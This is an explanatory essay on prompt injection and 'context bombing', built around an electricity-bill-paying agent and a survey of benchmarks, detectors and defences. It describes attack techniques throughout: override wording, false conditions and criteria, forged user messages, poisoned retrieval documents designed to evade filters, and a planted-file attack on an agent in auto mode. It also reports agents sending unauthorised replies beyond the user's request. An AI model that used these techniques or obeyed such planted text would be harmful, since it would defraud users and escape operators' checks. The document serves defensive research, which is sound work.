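The narrow definition follows from this comparison, since the fault in SQL injection is that data acts as a command. In 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues applied the idea to real applications built on language models in *Not what you've signed up for*, a paper on indirect prompt injection. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a successful injection as one where the model treats the planted text "as an instruction to follow, rather than as data to process".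 They say imperative sentences drive all prompt injections, and they trained a small model to delete such sentences when they are unrelated to the task. This cut the average attack success rate on three benchmarks from over 40% to about 2%.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a widely used list of the main security risks in LLM applications. Its entry on prompt injection has moved towards the broad definition. An earlier version, *LLM01*, described malicious users overwriting the system prompt and outside content hijacking a conversation. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) requires only that prompts alter the model's behaviour or output "in unintended ways". The 2026 edition also includes input from legitimate users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).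 Under this definition, text can count as a prompt injection even if it contains no instruction and no adversary is involved.

The broad definition depends heavily on the word "unintended". The developer of a bill-paying agent intends the bill to affect what the agent does, because the agent couldn't pay otherwise. An altered bill determines the payment in the same way as a genuine one, and the resulting payment is unintended only because the account number is false. So the text and the agent's behaviour may not be enough to tell whether a prompt injection has taken place.

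A third approach puts the fault in the application's design. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 statement from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C defines prompt injection as developers combining their own instructions with untrusted content, then treating the model's response as if a firm boundary separated the two.

David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. An agent that pays an altered account number fits this description whether or not it obeyed a planted instruction. But David C's example is a CV with a hidden order to approve the candidate, so it isn't clear whether he would also include agents misled by a false fact.

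### Three tests on five electricity bills

Three questions help to separate the cases:

- **The obedience test:** does the text work because the model obeys it?
- **The data-only test:** would the text still work on a model that uses documents as information but never follows instructions found in them?
- **The careful-reader test:** would the text mislead a careful person who had the same sources?

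The data-only test uses a hypothetical model that developers train their models to resemble. It shows how much of a problem would remain if that training succeeded completely.

The table applies the tests to five illustrative versions of the electricity bill. The answers come from reasoning about the cases, not from experiments. The second version uses the service-charge note from Weng and colleagues.

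| Version of the bill | Works through obedience? | Works on a data-only model? | Misleads a careful person? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore previous instructions and pay a stranger | Yes | No | No | Narrow prompt injection |
| Note asking for an extra payment | Mostly | Sometimes | Possibly | Both |
| Altered account number | No | Yes | Yes, unless another source shows the right number | Context bombing |
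| Paragraph on a forbidden subject | No | Yes | No | Context bombing |
| Chain of references to corrected invoices | Partly | Yes | For a while | Mostly context bombing |

The extra-payment note is hard to classify because a bill is a request for money. The note is worded as an order, but it also implies that the user owes a service charge. A model that ignored the order might still accept the charge as part of the bill and pay it to complete the user's task. A careful person might do the same, although the second account should make them suspicious.

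In the chain of references, the agent opens the next invoice mainly because the user wants it to pay the right amount. A model that never took orders from documents would have the same reason to continue, even though "see corrected invoice" is also grammatically an order. A person would probably follow the first few references and then phone the supplier.

The careful-reader test separates context bombs that would mislead a careful person from those that would not, and the two kinds need different remedies. Someone who finds a paragraph about weapons on an electricity bill will think it odd and pay the bill anyway, so a model with better judgement about context could do the same. An altered account number can mislead even a careful person, and better judgement would not help a model unless it had another source to check the number against.

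### False conditions and false criteria

The hardest cases to classify contain claims that leave the agent with only one sensible action. AgentLure, a benchmark that Weng and colleagues built to test defences, contains many such cases. It has 40 context-dependent tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Each task appears once with each of eight kinds of planted text, which gives 320 attacked samples.

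Weng and colleagues call the eight kinds "attack vectors." The answers in the last column below are interpretations of their definitions and could change with the wording of a particular text.

| Vector | What the planted text tries to do | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Tool injection | Make the agent choose the wrong tool | Order or claim |
| Argument injection | Put the adversary's values into a legitimate tool call | Claim |
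| Condition injection | Make the agent accept a made-up condition or prerequisite | Claim |
| Reasoning injection | Supply false evidence or criteria for comparing options | Claim |
| Memory injection | Store harmful content that affects a later task | Order or claim |
| Handoff injection | Pass misleading instructions from one agent to another | Order |
| Skill injection | Hide a harmful step in a useful-looking skill file | Order |
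| Workflow injection | Change a series of steps so that the adversary's action seems valid | Order or claim |

An electricity bill could contain a made-up condition, such as a line saying that the supplier accepts payments only from customers who have paid a deposit into a new account. The line doesn't tell the agent to do anything. But an agent that believes the line might pay the deposit, because the user asked it to pay the bill and paying the deposit seems to be the only way to do that.

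Adversaries can rewrite almost any order as a condition in this way. For example, "Pay this account" becomes "The supplier requires a payment to this account first". If developers trained models to ignore every order in a document, adversaries could rewrite many of their orders like this, and the narrow definition would no longer cover the rewritten text. That text might be less effective, because it has to convince the agent that the condition is real.

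Planting false criteria is less like giving the agent an order. Suppose the user asks the agent to find a reliable electricity supplier, and a planted page claims that experts measure reliability by a certificate that only one company holds. The agent still compares the suppliers itself, but by a standard the adversary chose.

Some attacks combine a claim with an order. In one that Wang and colleagues tested, the planted text says the user has given up the original goal, then asks for a different output. The false claim gives the model a reason to obey, so the attack passes the obedience test while relying on deception.

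Weng and colleagues describe their attacks as hidden instructions but define them in a way that doesn't require one. An adversary adds a payload p to an item c in the context, which changes the item to c′ = c ⊕ p and the whole context from Cₜ to C′ₜ. With q as the user's request and π as the agent's way of choosing an action, the attack succeeds if

π(q, C′ₜ) ≢ π(q, Cₜ)

The symbol ≢ means the two actions are not equivalent for the user's task. A false condition or a refusal trigger meets this definition if it changes the next action.

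Weng and colleagues tested AgentLure on an agent running on GPT-4o mini. With no defence, the planted text achieved its goal in 28.8% of attacked runs, and the most effective vector succeeded in 55%. When they told the model to treat outside content as data and not to follow instructions in it, the overall success rate was 33.1% and the highest rate for a single vector was 77.5%. The overall increase could be chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and a model told to ignore instructions may still follow them, so this doesn't truly test an agent that treats outside content only as data.

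The same results show how an injection can cause harm even when the adversary's goal isn't met. The agent completed 92.5% of the tasks without an attack, but only 38.4% with one. In at least 32.8% of attacked runs, then, the agent neither completed the user's task nor did what the adversary wanted. Some of these agents may have stopped because they noticed the attack. For a user whose bill goes unpaid, the result is much the same as if someone had planted a refusal trigger.

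### The case for a single name

Commentators who call context bombs prompt injections can cite Tracebit's strings as well as the broad definition. Many of the strings include ordinary injection wording, and a news report quoted by Schneier on Security describes them as orders to do something that the attacking model's guardrails forbid. Both techniques exploit the same weakness: once a system includes untrusted data in a query to a language model, that data influences the output. Help Net Security quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger describing this weakness.

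The best reply is that a refusal trigger written as an order works only if the model disobeys it. A model that carried out the forbidden order would give the defender a dangerous answer and might then continue its attack. Caution therefore protects a model against ordinary injections but not against refusal triggers, and using one name for both could hide this difference.

Rehberger's remark is also true of honest documents, so it doesn't distinguish a harmful influence from the one the user wanted.

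### Attacks through the environment

Rehberger's August 2026 attack, which Willison agreed was not a classic prompt injection, targeted Claude Code running on Anthropic's Opus 5. Claude Code was in auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action instead of asking the user to approve it. According to Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, the agent downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran code that loads a common software module. The archive contained a file named so that the code would load it too, which ran the attacker's program. Rehberger claims the attack works 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

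Willison's view of the attack matters because he coined the term "prompt injection" and still uses it narrowly. Earlier that month, he described the risk as someone smuggling malicious instructions into content that an agent reads.

Rehberger's attack supports treating context bombing as a separate category, but only indirectly. It shows that an adversary can exploit an agent's wrong assumptions about its surroundings without giving it an order. However, a context bomb has to affect the model through text in its context. The harmful file in this attack took effect when the computer ran it, and the agent didn't need to read it, so the attack doesn't show that the file's text misled the model.

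A more general objection to separating orders from misleading facts is David C's point that the model only predicts the next token from the text so far. On this view, people can sort planted text into orders and facts, but the model processes both the same way.

The categories can still be useful because the model responds to them differently. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, which Willison summarises, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models recognise roles largely by writing style. One of their attacks imitates the way a model writes its private reasoning. When they reworded the text to remove this style but kept the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. That attack depended on the text appearing to come from a more trusted source, whereas a false account number only has to look like a real one.

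Another example from Willison is harder to classify. He imagines a malicious software package whose documentation tells users to download files with a particular command before testing the package. The command runs a second malicious package. The agent obeys an instruction in untrusted text, but the user wanted it to follow installation instructions, and a careful programmer might run the same command.

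### The argument against separating instructions from data

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, reject the idea that prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in data. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent needs to know whether the approval is real. If a defence stops the agent from relying on anything in the email, it will also reject genuine approvals.

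Agents also have to follow some of the instructions they read, because skill files, stored memories and messages from colleagues often contain instructions by design. Weng et al. make the same point with the example of a user who tells an agent to do what Alice asked in her email. If the agent treats the email only as data, it can't carry out the user's request.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose a different test, based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The theory judges a flow of information by five things: who sends it, who receives it, who it is about, what type of information it is, and under what conditions the sender may pass it on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend this to an agent's actions. An attack gives the agent false information about one of the five, which would make the action appropriate if it were true. For instance, the altered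 account number misidentifies the receiver, and a forged approval makes it look as if the conditions have been met.

On this account, a classic prompt injection is a kind of misleading document, because an order to ignore previous instructions works by falsely claiming the authority to cancel them. Commentators usually classify the two the other way round, treating a misleading document as a kind of prompt injection.

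To test the idea, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model, the attacker, write emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had authorised the assistant to read emails but not to send any, and the attacker tried to make it send one. The attacker had three attempts, and in each it could revise its email up to 15 times with feedback from another model. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

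The attacker most often forged an earlier message from the user. In one run, the assistant treated permission in a forged message as something the user had "explicitly stated". The emails also worked on other models without further changes, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

These results expose a difficulty with the obedience test. The assistant obeyed an instruction in untrusted text, but it did so because it believed the instruction came from its user. A model that never follows instructions in documents must still decide whether a quoted message is part of a document or a real instruction from the user. That decision can require the same judgement about truth and authority that separating data from instructions was supposed to make unnecessary.

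Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can block every such attack without blocking some legitimate actions. Their proof compares two situations, w₁ and w₂, that look the same to the agent. Applied to the electricity bill, a notice gives a new account number. In w₁ the account belongs to the supplier, and in w₂ it belongs to an adversary. If the agent can't check the number and observes O(w₁) = O(w₂), then

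P(pay | w₁) = P(pay | w₂) = p

The agent pays the adversary with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine notice with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so a more suspicious agent pays fewer adversaries but refuses more genuine notices.

The proof doesn't establish that such a pair of situations always exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify. If the agent can ask the user or check the supplier's cryptographic signature, it may be able to tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision. This is plausible, but their proof can't show it.

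Separating instructions from data still has some value. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that it is justified for simple uses, and the DataFilter results suggest that it can stop many ordinary injections. It may do little against false claims of authority, which two injection detectors recognised about as well as chance in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired-email experiment. Even so, it seems better to add other defences than to abandon this one.

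Contextual integrity also fits some context bombs poorly. A paragraph about biological weapons on an electricity bill makes an appropriate action look dangerous, rather than making a forbidden action look appropriate, and it needn't contain a false claim about anyone's identity or permission. The theory could probably describe this as a mistake about the type of information involved, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested only attacks meant to make an agent act, not ones meant to make it stop.

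### What depends on the label

The choice of definition affects which attacks a security test covers. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios. According to Willison, none of the 720 attempts against three Claude models succeeded. Later in August, Rehberger reported that his attack on one of those models, Opus 5, succeeded 80% of the time. Both results can be correct if the evaluation didn't include attacks like his. A buyer who used the broad definition might have taken the evaluation as evidence of protection against Rehberger's attack.

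The distinction also affects how organisations count incidents. OWASP's 2026 list has separate entries for misinformation, which includes misleading output that influences an agent's action, and unbounded consumption, which covers excessive use of a model. A planted document that causes a wrong payment could count as prompt injection because of how it reached the agent, or as misinformation because of its effect. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten if risks were ranked only by number of incidents, while misinformation is among the most frequent risks. OWASP attributes the low number of injections to security teams' efforts to stop them, but differences in classification could also contribute.

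A definition can also limit what a defence detects. A filter trained to remove imperative sentences won't catch an altered account number in a bill. Wang and colleagues didn't claim to stop that attack, which isn't a prompt injection by their definition. Weng and colleagues' ARGUS auditor examines the evidence behind an action, so it can in principle flag a false claim as well as an order. David C recommends ordinary software limits on what an agent may do, which can reduce the damage whether the agent followed the adversary's order or relied on a false statement.

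Defenders who use context bombs have a similar reason to know how each one works. If developers train models to ignore orders in documents, Tracebit's September payload, which is an order to stop, should become less effective. The fake penetration-test report should still work on agents that believe it, because it only makes a false claim about which targets are real.

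## Why legitimate-looking text is hard to detect

A detector examines text before the agent reads it and either removes suspicious material or stops the task and alerts a person. Many detectors are small classifiers that operators can add without changing the agent or its model. A detector works only if planted text differs from ordinary text in a way software can measure.

### What a detector can look for

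| Signal | What the detector measures | When the signal disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Similarity to known injected instructions | The text only makes claims |
| Odd wording | How badly a language model predicts the text | A language model wrote or polished the text |
| Repetition of the query | Overlap with the user's question | The text covers the subject without quoting the question |
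| Unusual embeddings | Vectors far from the other documents, or packed tightly together | The text is on topic and differs from other planted texts |
| Conflict | Contradictions between documents | No other retrieved document covers the point |

The usual measure of odd wording is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Strings of meaningless tokens, like those in some jamming attacks, score much higher than ordinary prose.

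An adversary can run the same perplexity check before planting text. *Confundo* (2026) describes a generator of misleading documents that is trained to produce low-perplexity text, with a length limit because long texts attract attention. Perplexity also does little to expose an altered account number, because account numbers are hard to predict and a language model would give the real one about as low a probability as the false one.

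People also have trouble spotting fluent planted text. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten people with experience in language-processing research rated 600 documents. They flagged 83.3% of the documents from an older attack that produces garbled text, 56.7% of those from PoisonedRAG, and 14.7% of the fluent documents from the paper's own attack. The raters judged whether a document looked suspicious, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done with time to check the claims.

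Combining signals helps only if the planted text shows at least one of them. The detector in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) looks for override phrases, strange formatting, contradictions within a document, contradictions between documents, and outlying vectors. The paper acknowledges that replacing a value while leaving the surrounding text alone produces none of these signals. The altered electricity bill would therefore show none of them unless the agent had also retrieved a document with the right number.

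### How well detectors find commands

Explicit commands are the easiest signal to detect, although detectors vary widely. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on tool results from two simulated environments, AgentDojo (banking, travel and office work) and τ-bench (customer service). Liu replayed the correct tool calls without running a model, which guaranteed harmless results, then inserted known attacks and repeated the calls. A third test used BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with inserted instructions.

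The table shows the share of attacks that four of the detectors caught when set to flag 1% of harmless texts by mistake.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

Liu attributes the differences to the form of the training data. PIGuard's training set contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of tool results. PIGuard detected those 53 no better than the ones it hadn't seen.

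The detectors' false alarm rates varied just as much. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo results, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks, while Horizon-Labs flagged none of those results. PIGuard gave its highest score to a harmless message confirming a password change.

Horizon-Labs's results are good evidence that a detector can find commands in realistic tool results. But they are upper bounds on detection performance, because Liu used fixed attacks and an adversary could adapt the wording to evade a particular detector. The test also doesn't cover text that only makes a false claim, because every attack contained an instruction.

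### Two emails that differ in one clause

To test detectors on text without commands, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. In one example, a contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. The department claims in one version that company rules already authorise the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements, and says in the other that an automated reply would be fine. Both versions mention the assistant without using typical injection wording.

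The researchers ran two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard on all 8,400 emails and measured how well the scores separated false authorisations from neutral clauses. Their measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is equivalent to a simple comparison:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the detector's score for a randomly chosen email with a false authorisation, and s⁻ is its score for a randomly chosen neutral email. A perfect detector always gives the email with the false authorisation the higher score, so its AUROC is 1. Random scoring does this half the time, giving an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold.

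Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59. Given two emails, one with a false authorisation and one without, Prompt Guard 2 would pick out the false authorisation 59 times in 100, and the older version would do slightly worse than chance. In Liu's tests, Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the explicit commands in tool results, so the lack of explicit commands in the emails probably accounts for much of the difference.

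Training partly explains the result, since Meta built these detectors to find injections and jailbreaks, not false claims of permission. A detector trained to find such claims might well learn to recognise phrases like "pre-authorised". It would then also flag emails that report real authorisations, because they use the same phrases.

The false clause was also a fairly weak attack. When the user had asked only for a summary, an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails with the clause and 49.8% of those without it. The agent's main fault was exceeding the user's request, which the clause made only slightly worse.

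### Poisoned documents without the usual traces

Documents planted in knowledge-poisoning attacks are often easy to filter. Many attacks copy the user's expected question into each document, and the vectors of documents written for the same question tend to cluster tightly. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple filter that removes any retrieved document containing a close match to the user's question. The filter kept the success rates of PoisonedRAG and two other attacks below 12% on every open model and dataset tested.

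Jung and colleagues then designed documents without these traces. Each mixes the false claim with harmless material on the same subject, and software changes some words to spread the documents' vectors apart. With ten such documents per question on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 61.8% of the time on GPT-5.4 mini and 55.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over seven defences. Against the question filter alone, the rates were 75.5% and 72.2%.

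Leaving the question out of a planted document makes it harder to filter but also harder to retrieve, because documents that quote the question rank higher in the search results. On three open models, CamoDocs, which leaves the question out, had average success rates of 61–63% on HotpotQA but only 32–35% on Natural Questions and 25–26% on MS MARCO. PoisonedRAG, which quotes the question, did better on the last two datasets, averaging 42–46%, even though the question filter stopped nearly all of its attacks.

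CamoDocs' word changes also produce out-of-place terms, and its documents have an average perplexity of about 400 when measured with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A fluency check or an attentive reader might catch many of these documents.

### What clustering filters cost

The strongest defence against CamoDocs was TrustRAG, which removes groups of unusually similar documents and documents that conflict with the model's training data. It cut the attack's success rate to 23.9% on GPT-5.4 mini and 8.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it could also remove genuine documents, because those about the same event resemble each other and are most useful when they contain information missing from the training data.

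Jung and colleagues measured the downside of TrustRAG by running it with no attack on two sets of questions. NeoQA is about fictional events, so a model can answer only from the documents. HotpotQA uses Wikipedia facts that a model may have learned in training. The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Result without an attack | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents that TrustRAG removed | 91.5% | 12.8% |
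| Accuracy with all retrieved documents | 29.1% | 49.1% |
| Accuracy with TrustRAG | 5.8% | 43.7% |
| Accuracy with no documents | 3.3% | 37.2% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed almost everything the system had retrieved, and the model did little better than with no documents. Changing the filter's threshold didn't solve the problem, since accuracy stayed between 4.3% and 12.6%. The effect of this filtering is much less visible on HotpotQA, where the model can often answer from memory after the filter removes the evidence.

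A bill-paying agent is closer to the NeoQA case, because it has to get the amount and account number from documents. The test used only one small model, and a better one might lose less accuracy on HotpotQA.

### False alarms when planted text is rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if planted text is rare. As an illustration, suppose that one document in 10,000 is planted, and that a detector catches 90% of planted documents and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. The probability that a flagged document is really planted is

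P(planted | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.90) / (0.0001 × 0.90 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009

In a million documents, the detector would catch 90 of the 100 planted ones and flag 9,999 genuine ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be true. Catching all 100 planted documents would barely change this, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make nearly half of the alarms true.

Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is this low requires testing it on a lot of harmless text. In Liu's tests, Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on 1,533 harmless τ-bench results. Its true rate could still be about 0.2%, and at that rate more than nine in ten alarms in the illustration would be false.

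The one-in-10,000 figure suits a scan of a whole collection better than a check on what an agent retrieves. Adversaries write planted documents to rank highly for particular questions, so these documents may be far more common among the top results for a targeted question, which would make an alarm there more likely to be correct.

Long documents make false alarms more likely if a detector divides them into short overlapping windows and flags the whole document when any window looks suspicious. Szczepaniak and colleagues give the formula for N windows with a false-alarm rate of p each:

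P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 1%, the formula gives 98% for a 2,000-word document, which has 402 windows. The real rate may be lower because the formula treats the windows as independent, but they overlap. The operator can also compensate with a stricter threshold. At that length, the researchers' own detector, DeFuse, still separated documents with explosive prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, so it can find commands that an agent wouldn't act on until later.

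Detectors also tend to raise false alarms on particular subjects. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, a 0-to-1 measure combining the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It still flagged 31% of harmless prompts chosen from public collections because they touched on security, instructions or similar subjects. In one training run, it gave attack scores of 0.9 or more to nearly a third of a larger set of harmless prompts, so raising the threshold slightly would have cleared few of them.

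These prompts were a stress test, and ordinary traffic would produce fewer false alarms. But such a detector might remove an electricity supplier's genuine warning about fake account changes, which could have helped the agent recognize the planted notice as fake.

### When the action looks legitimate too

A defender who can't recognise the planted text might instead check whether the agent's next action fits the user's request. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 papers on defences and judged that 34 of the defences can't support context-dependent tasks, where the agent must work out what to do partly from what it reads. Most benchmarks don't reveal this weakness because their requests specify the whole task, so a defence can ignore what the agent reads without lowering its score.

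Their benchmark, AgentPI, contains five kinds of context-dependent task with a matching attack for each. (AgentLure covers similar ground with eight kinds of attack.)

| Attack | What the agent has to do | What the planted text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Action switching | Use the tool that the user named | The choice of tool |
| Parameter manipulation | Copy a value from a document | The value |
| Branch divergence | Choose between two actions according to a fact | The fact |
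| Reasoning corruption | Compare or calculate, such as finding the lowest price | The comparison |
| Delegation exploitation | Follow the instructions in a document the user named | The instructions |

The researchers tested eight defences on agents running on GPT-4o mini. Two that monitor the agent's actions, Progent and Melon, reduced action switching and delegation exploitation to almost zero. They were much less effective against the other three attacks. Progent checks whether the rules allow a tool call, and a payment to a false account number passes that check because the user asked for a payment.

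How much risk remained is unclear. The paper's discussion reports no significant improvement on those three attacks, but its summary seems to compare success rates below 50% with a baseline above 70%, which would be a real reduction. The results also come from one small, old model.

Progent protected against action switching, but the agent using it completed fewer than 30% of its tasks even without an attack. It also ran faster than an undefended agent, which Wang, Li and colleagues attribute to its refusing many tasks early. The defences that only reworded or marked up the text kept the agent useful but gave it almost no protection.

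### Strange, false or unauthorised

Detecting planted text can mean checking whether it is strange, such as a paragraph about weapons on an electricity bill, whether its claims are true, such as the account number on the bill, or whether its source has the authority to decide the matter. Questions of authority can arise even when the text is genuine. The supplier can decide which account its customers should pay into, but only the user can decide whether the agent may take the money from their savings.

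Spotting strange text is the only one of these three problems that a detector can generally solve from the text alone. A detector that sees only the text, like the agent in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof, can't tell a supplier's notice of a new account from a thief's identical one. Its AUROC over many such notices would be exactly 0.5, no matter how well its developers trained it.

Some false claims are easier to detect because the text contradicts itself. For example, the items on a bill may not add up to the total. The check digits in an international bank account number also reveal most typing errors, but a thief's account number has valid check digits too.

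A model can also reject claims that contradict what it learned in training, as GPT-5.2 did with most of DenialRAG's planted answers, but this check relies on information from outside the text.

The strongest evidence that legitimate-looking planted text can be detected comes from methods that examine how documents affect the model. *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its context as it writes. Attention is normally spread over several documents, but in poisoned runs it concentrated on the planted ones. This signal can remain even when the planted text is fluent. Checks for low model confidence can miss poisoned answers, because the researchers found that these could have even lower perplexity, meaning higher confidence, than normal ones. The attention signal avoids this weakness.

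Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for influential words that recur across the retrieved documents, then check whether those words cause the answer. They report strong detection on three question-answering benchmarks and six models, and their method can also identify the answer the adversary wanted.

Both methods measure influence, and a genuine document can be just as influential as a planted one. If only one bill contains the account number, the agent should concentrate on that bill whether or not someone has altered it. Chen and colleagues' method also looks for repetition across documents, which a single altered bill doesn't create. These methods seem most useful when several planted documents compete with genuine ones. The same probably applies to BiasDef, Wu and Saxena's filter for accurate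 but one-sided passages, which looks for a skewed range of viewpoints in the search results.

An agent can judge authority more easily when it has more than the suspicious text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the user's request, which the detectors didn't, and it sent almost no unauthorised replies to the original emails from the paired-email experiment. In one example, it identified the sender as the source of the claim of permission.

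Messages forged to look like the user's usually still fooled the agent, because an adversary can write a quoted approval as easily as any other text. To judge where a message came from, the agent needs a record the adversary can't write to, such as the harness's own log of which messages the user typed.

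## What defences stop and what they miss

An operator who can't recognise planted text can still limit its effects. A defence can act on the text itself, the agent's plan, the comparison between sources, the agent's next action, or its time and spending limits. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, warn against directly comparing results for defences that work at different layers, and add that studies of agents use different tasks and threat models. A low attack success rate may also cover only one of the three effects of a context bomb; for example, a defence that prevents a wrong payment can still leave the bill unpaid.

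### Separating instructions from data

Providers train models to rank a user's instructions above any instructions in a document. Operators can reinforce this with spotlighting, which in its simplest form puts markers around outside text and tells the model to ignore instructions between them. They can also repeat the user's request after each tool result. DataFilter deletes planted commands before the agent's model reads the document.

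Wang and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-4o. The table shows attack success rates on two benchmarks. The AgentDojo attack adds details such as the user's name to make the command look legitimate, while the InjecAgent attack is a plain command.

| Defence | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 34.4% |
| Spotlighting | 30.9% | 31.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 18.9% | 12.1% |
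| DataFilter | 0.0% | 2.0% |

DataFilter is a retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B that copies out each document without the injected parts. It also reads the user's request, because some commands in documents are harmless. For example, an email titled "TODOs for the week" consists mostly of commands, and a summary should include them. The researchers started from 19,000 ordinary examples and inserted simulated injections at random positions. They cut some texts short because early versions of the filter tended to add a made-up ending after deleting an injection. The finished filter reduced the agents' usefulness by about 1%. The tests didn't include attacks that software optimises against a model, and the researchers accept that the most sophisticated attacks may get through.

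If someone tampered with an electricity bill, DataFilter would probably delete an added instruction to pay a stranger but leave an altered account number in place. It might also remove a planted paragraph about biological weapons, because it is prompted to keep only content relevant to the user's task. But the filter is a language model, so it could refuse to process the paragraph, and the tests covered only injected commands.

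Markers help even less when the agent needs the document to decide what to do. Weng and colleagues found that attacks on AgentLure, the benchmark of context-dependent tasks, succeeded 34.7% of the time with markers around outside text, compared with 28.8% with no defence.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Another approach is to choose the agent's steps before it reads anything an adversary could have written. According to Wang, Li and colleagues, CaMeL does this by splitting the agent into a planner and an executor, so outside data can't affect the plan. For the electricity bill, the plan might be to open the latest bill, extract the amount and account number, and make one payment. A planted request for a second payment has no effect, because the plan contains only one.

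The bill still supplies the details of that payment, so an altered account number passes from the bill to the payment tool as planned. The DataFilter paper points out that such designs don't stop attacks that leave control flow (the order of the agent's steps) and data flow (the route information takes between them) unchanged. A false price in a document that the agent summarises changes neither, so the summary contains the wrong price.

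Some related systems label information by its source and don't let untrusted data trigger powerful actions. Such a rule would stop a payment to a thief's account, but also one to the real supplier, because either account number would come from a bill the system doesn't trust. Someone would have to approve each payment or mark the bill as trusted.

Weng and colleagues tested ACE and DRIFT, two designs that derive a plan from the user's request. They lowered the attack success rate on AgentLure to 11.6% and 8.1% respectively, although the most effective type of attack still succeeded 25% of the time against each. With no attack, agents using either design completed 80% of their tasks, compared with 92.5% for the undefended agent. Part of this loss is probably unavoidable, because a plan made before the agent reads a bill, for example, can't allow for everything the bill might legitimately require.

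A fixed plan should also limit wasted effort. If the plan calls for reading only one bill, the agent won't follow a chain of references to corrected invoices, though it would also miss a genuine correction. A refusal trigger could still work, because a model has to read the bill to extract the account number.

### Putting ten passages to a vote

Systems that answer questions from many documents can compare them. Suppose a customer asks which account an electricity supplier uses, and the retriever returns ten passages. The system gives the model one passage at a time, collects ten separate answers and takes the most common one. If every genuine passage names the right account and every planted passage names the adversary's, the votes are:

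| Planted passages | Votes for the right account | Votes for the adversary's account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | Right |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | Wrong |

The model reads each passage separately, so a planted passage can affect only the answer drawn from it. That answer counts as one vote, however persuasive the passage is.

This makes it possible to prove that some answers are safe. Let the adversary plant k′ of the k passages. The remaining k − k′ genuine passages give v₁ votes to the leading answer and v₂ to the runner-up. The planted votes can't change the winner if

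v₁ − v₂ > k′

The guarantee holds with three planted passages, because the margin among the genuine ones is 7, which is more than 3. It fails with six, because the margin is then only 4, which is less than 6.

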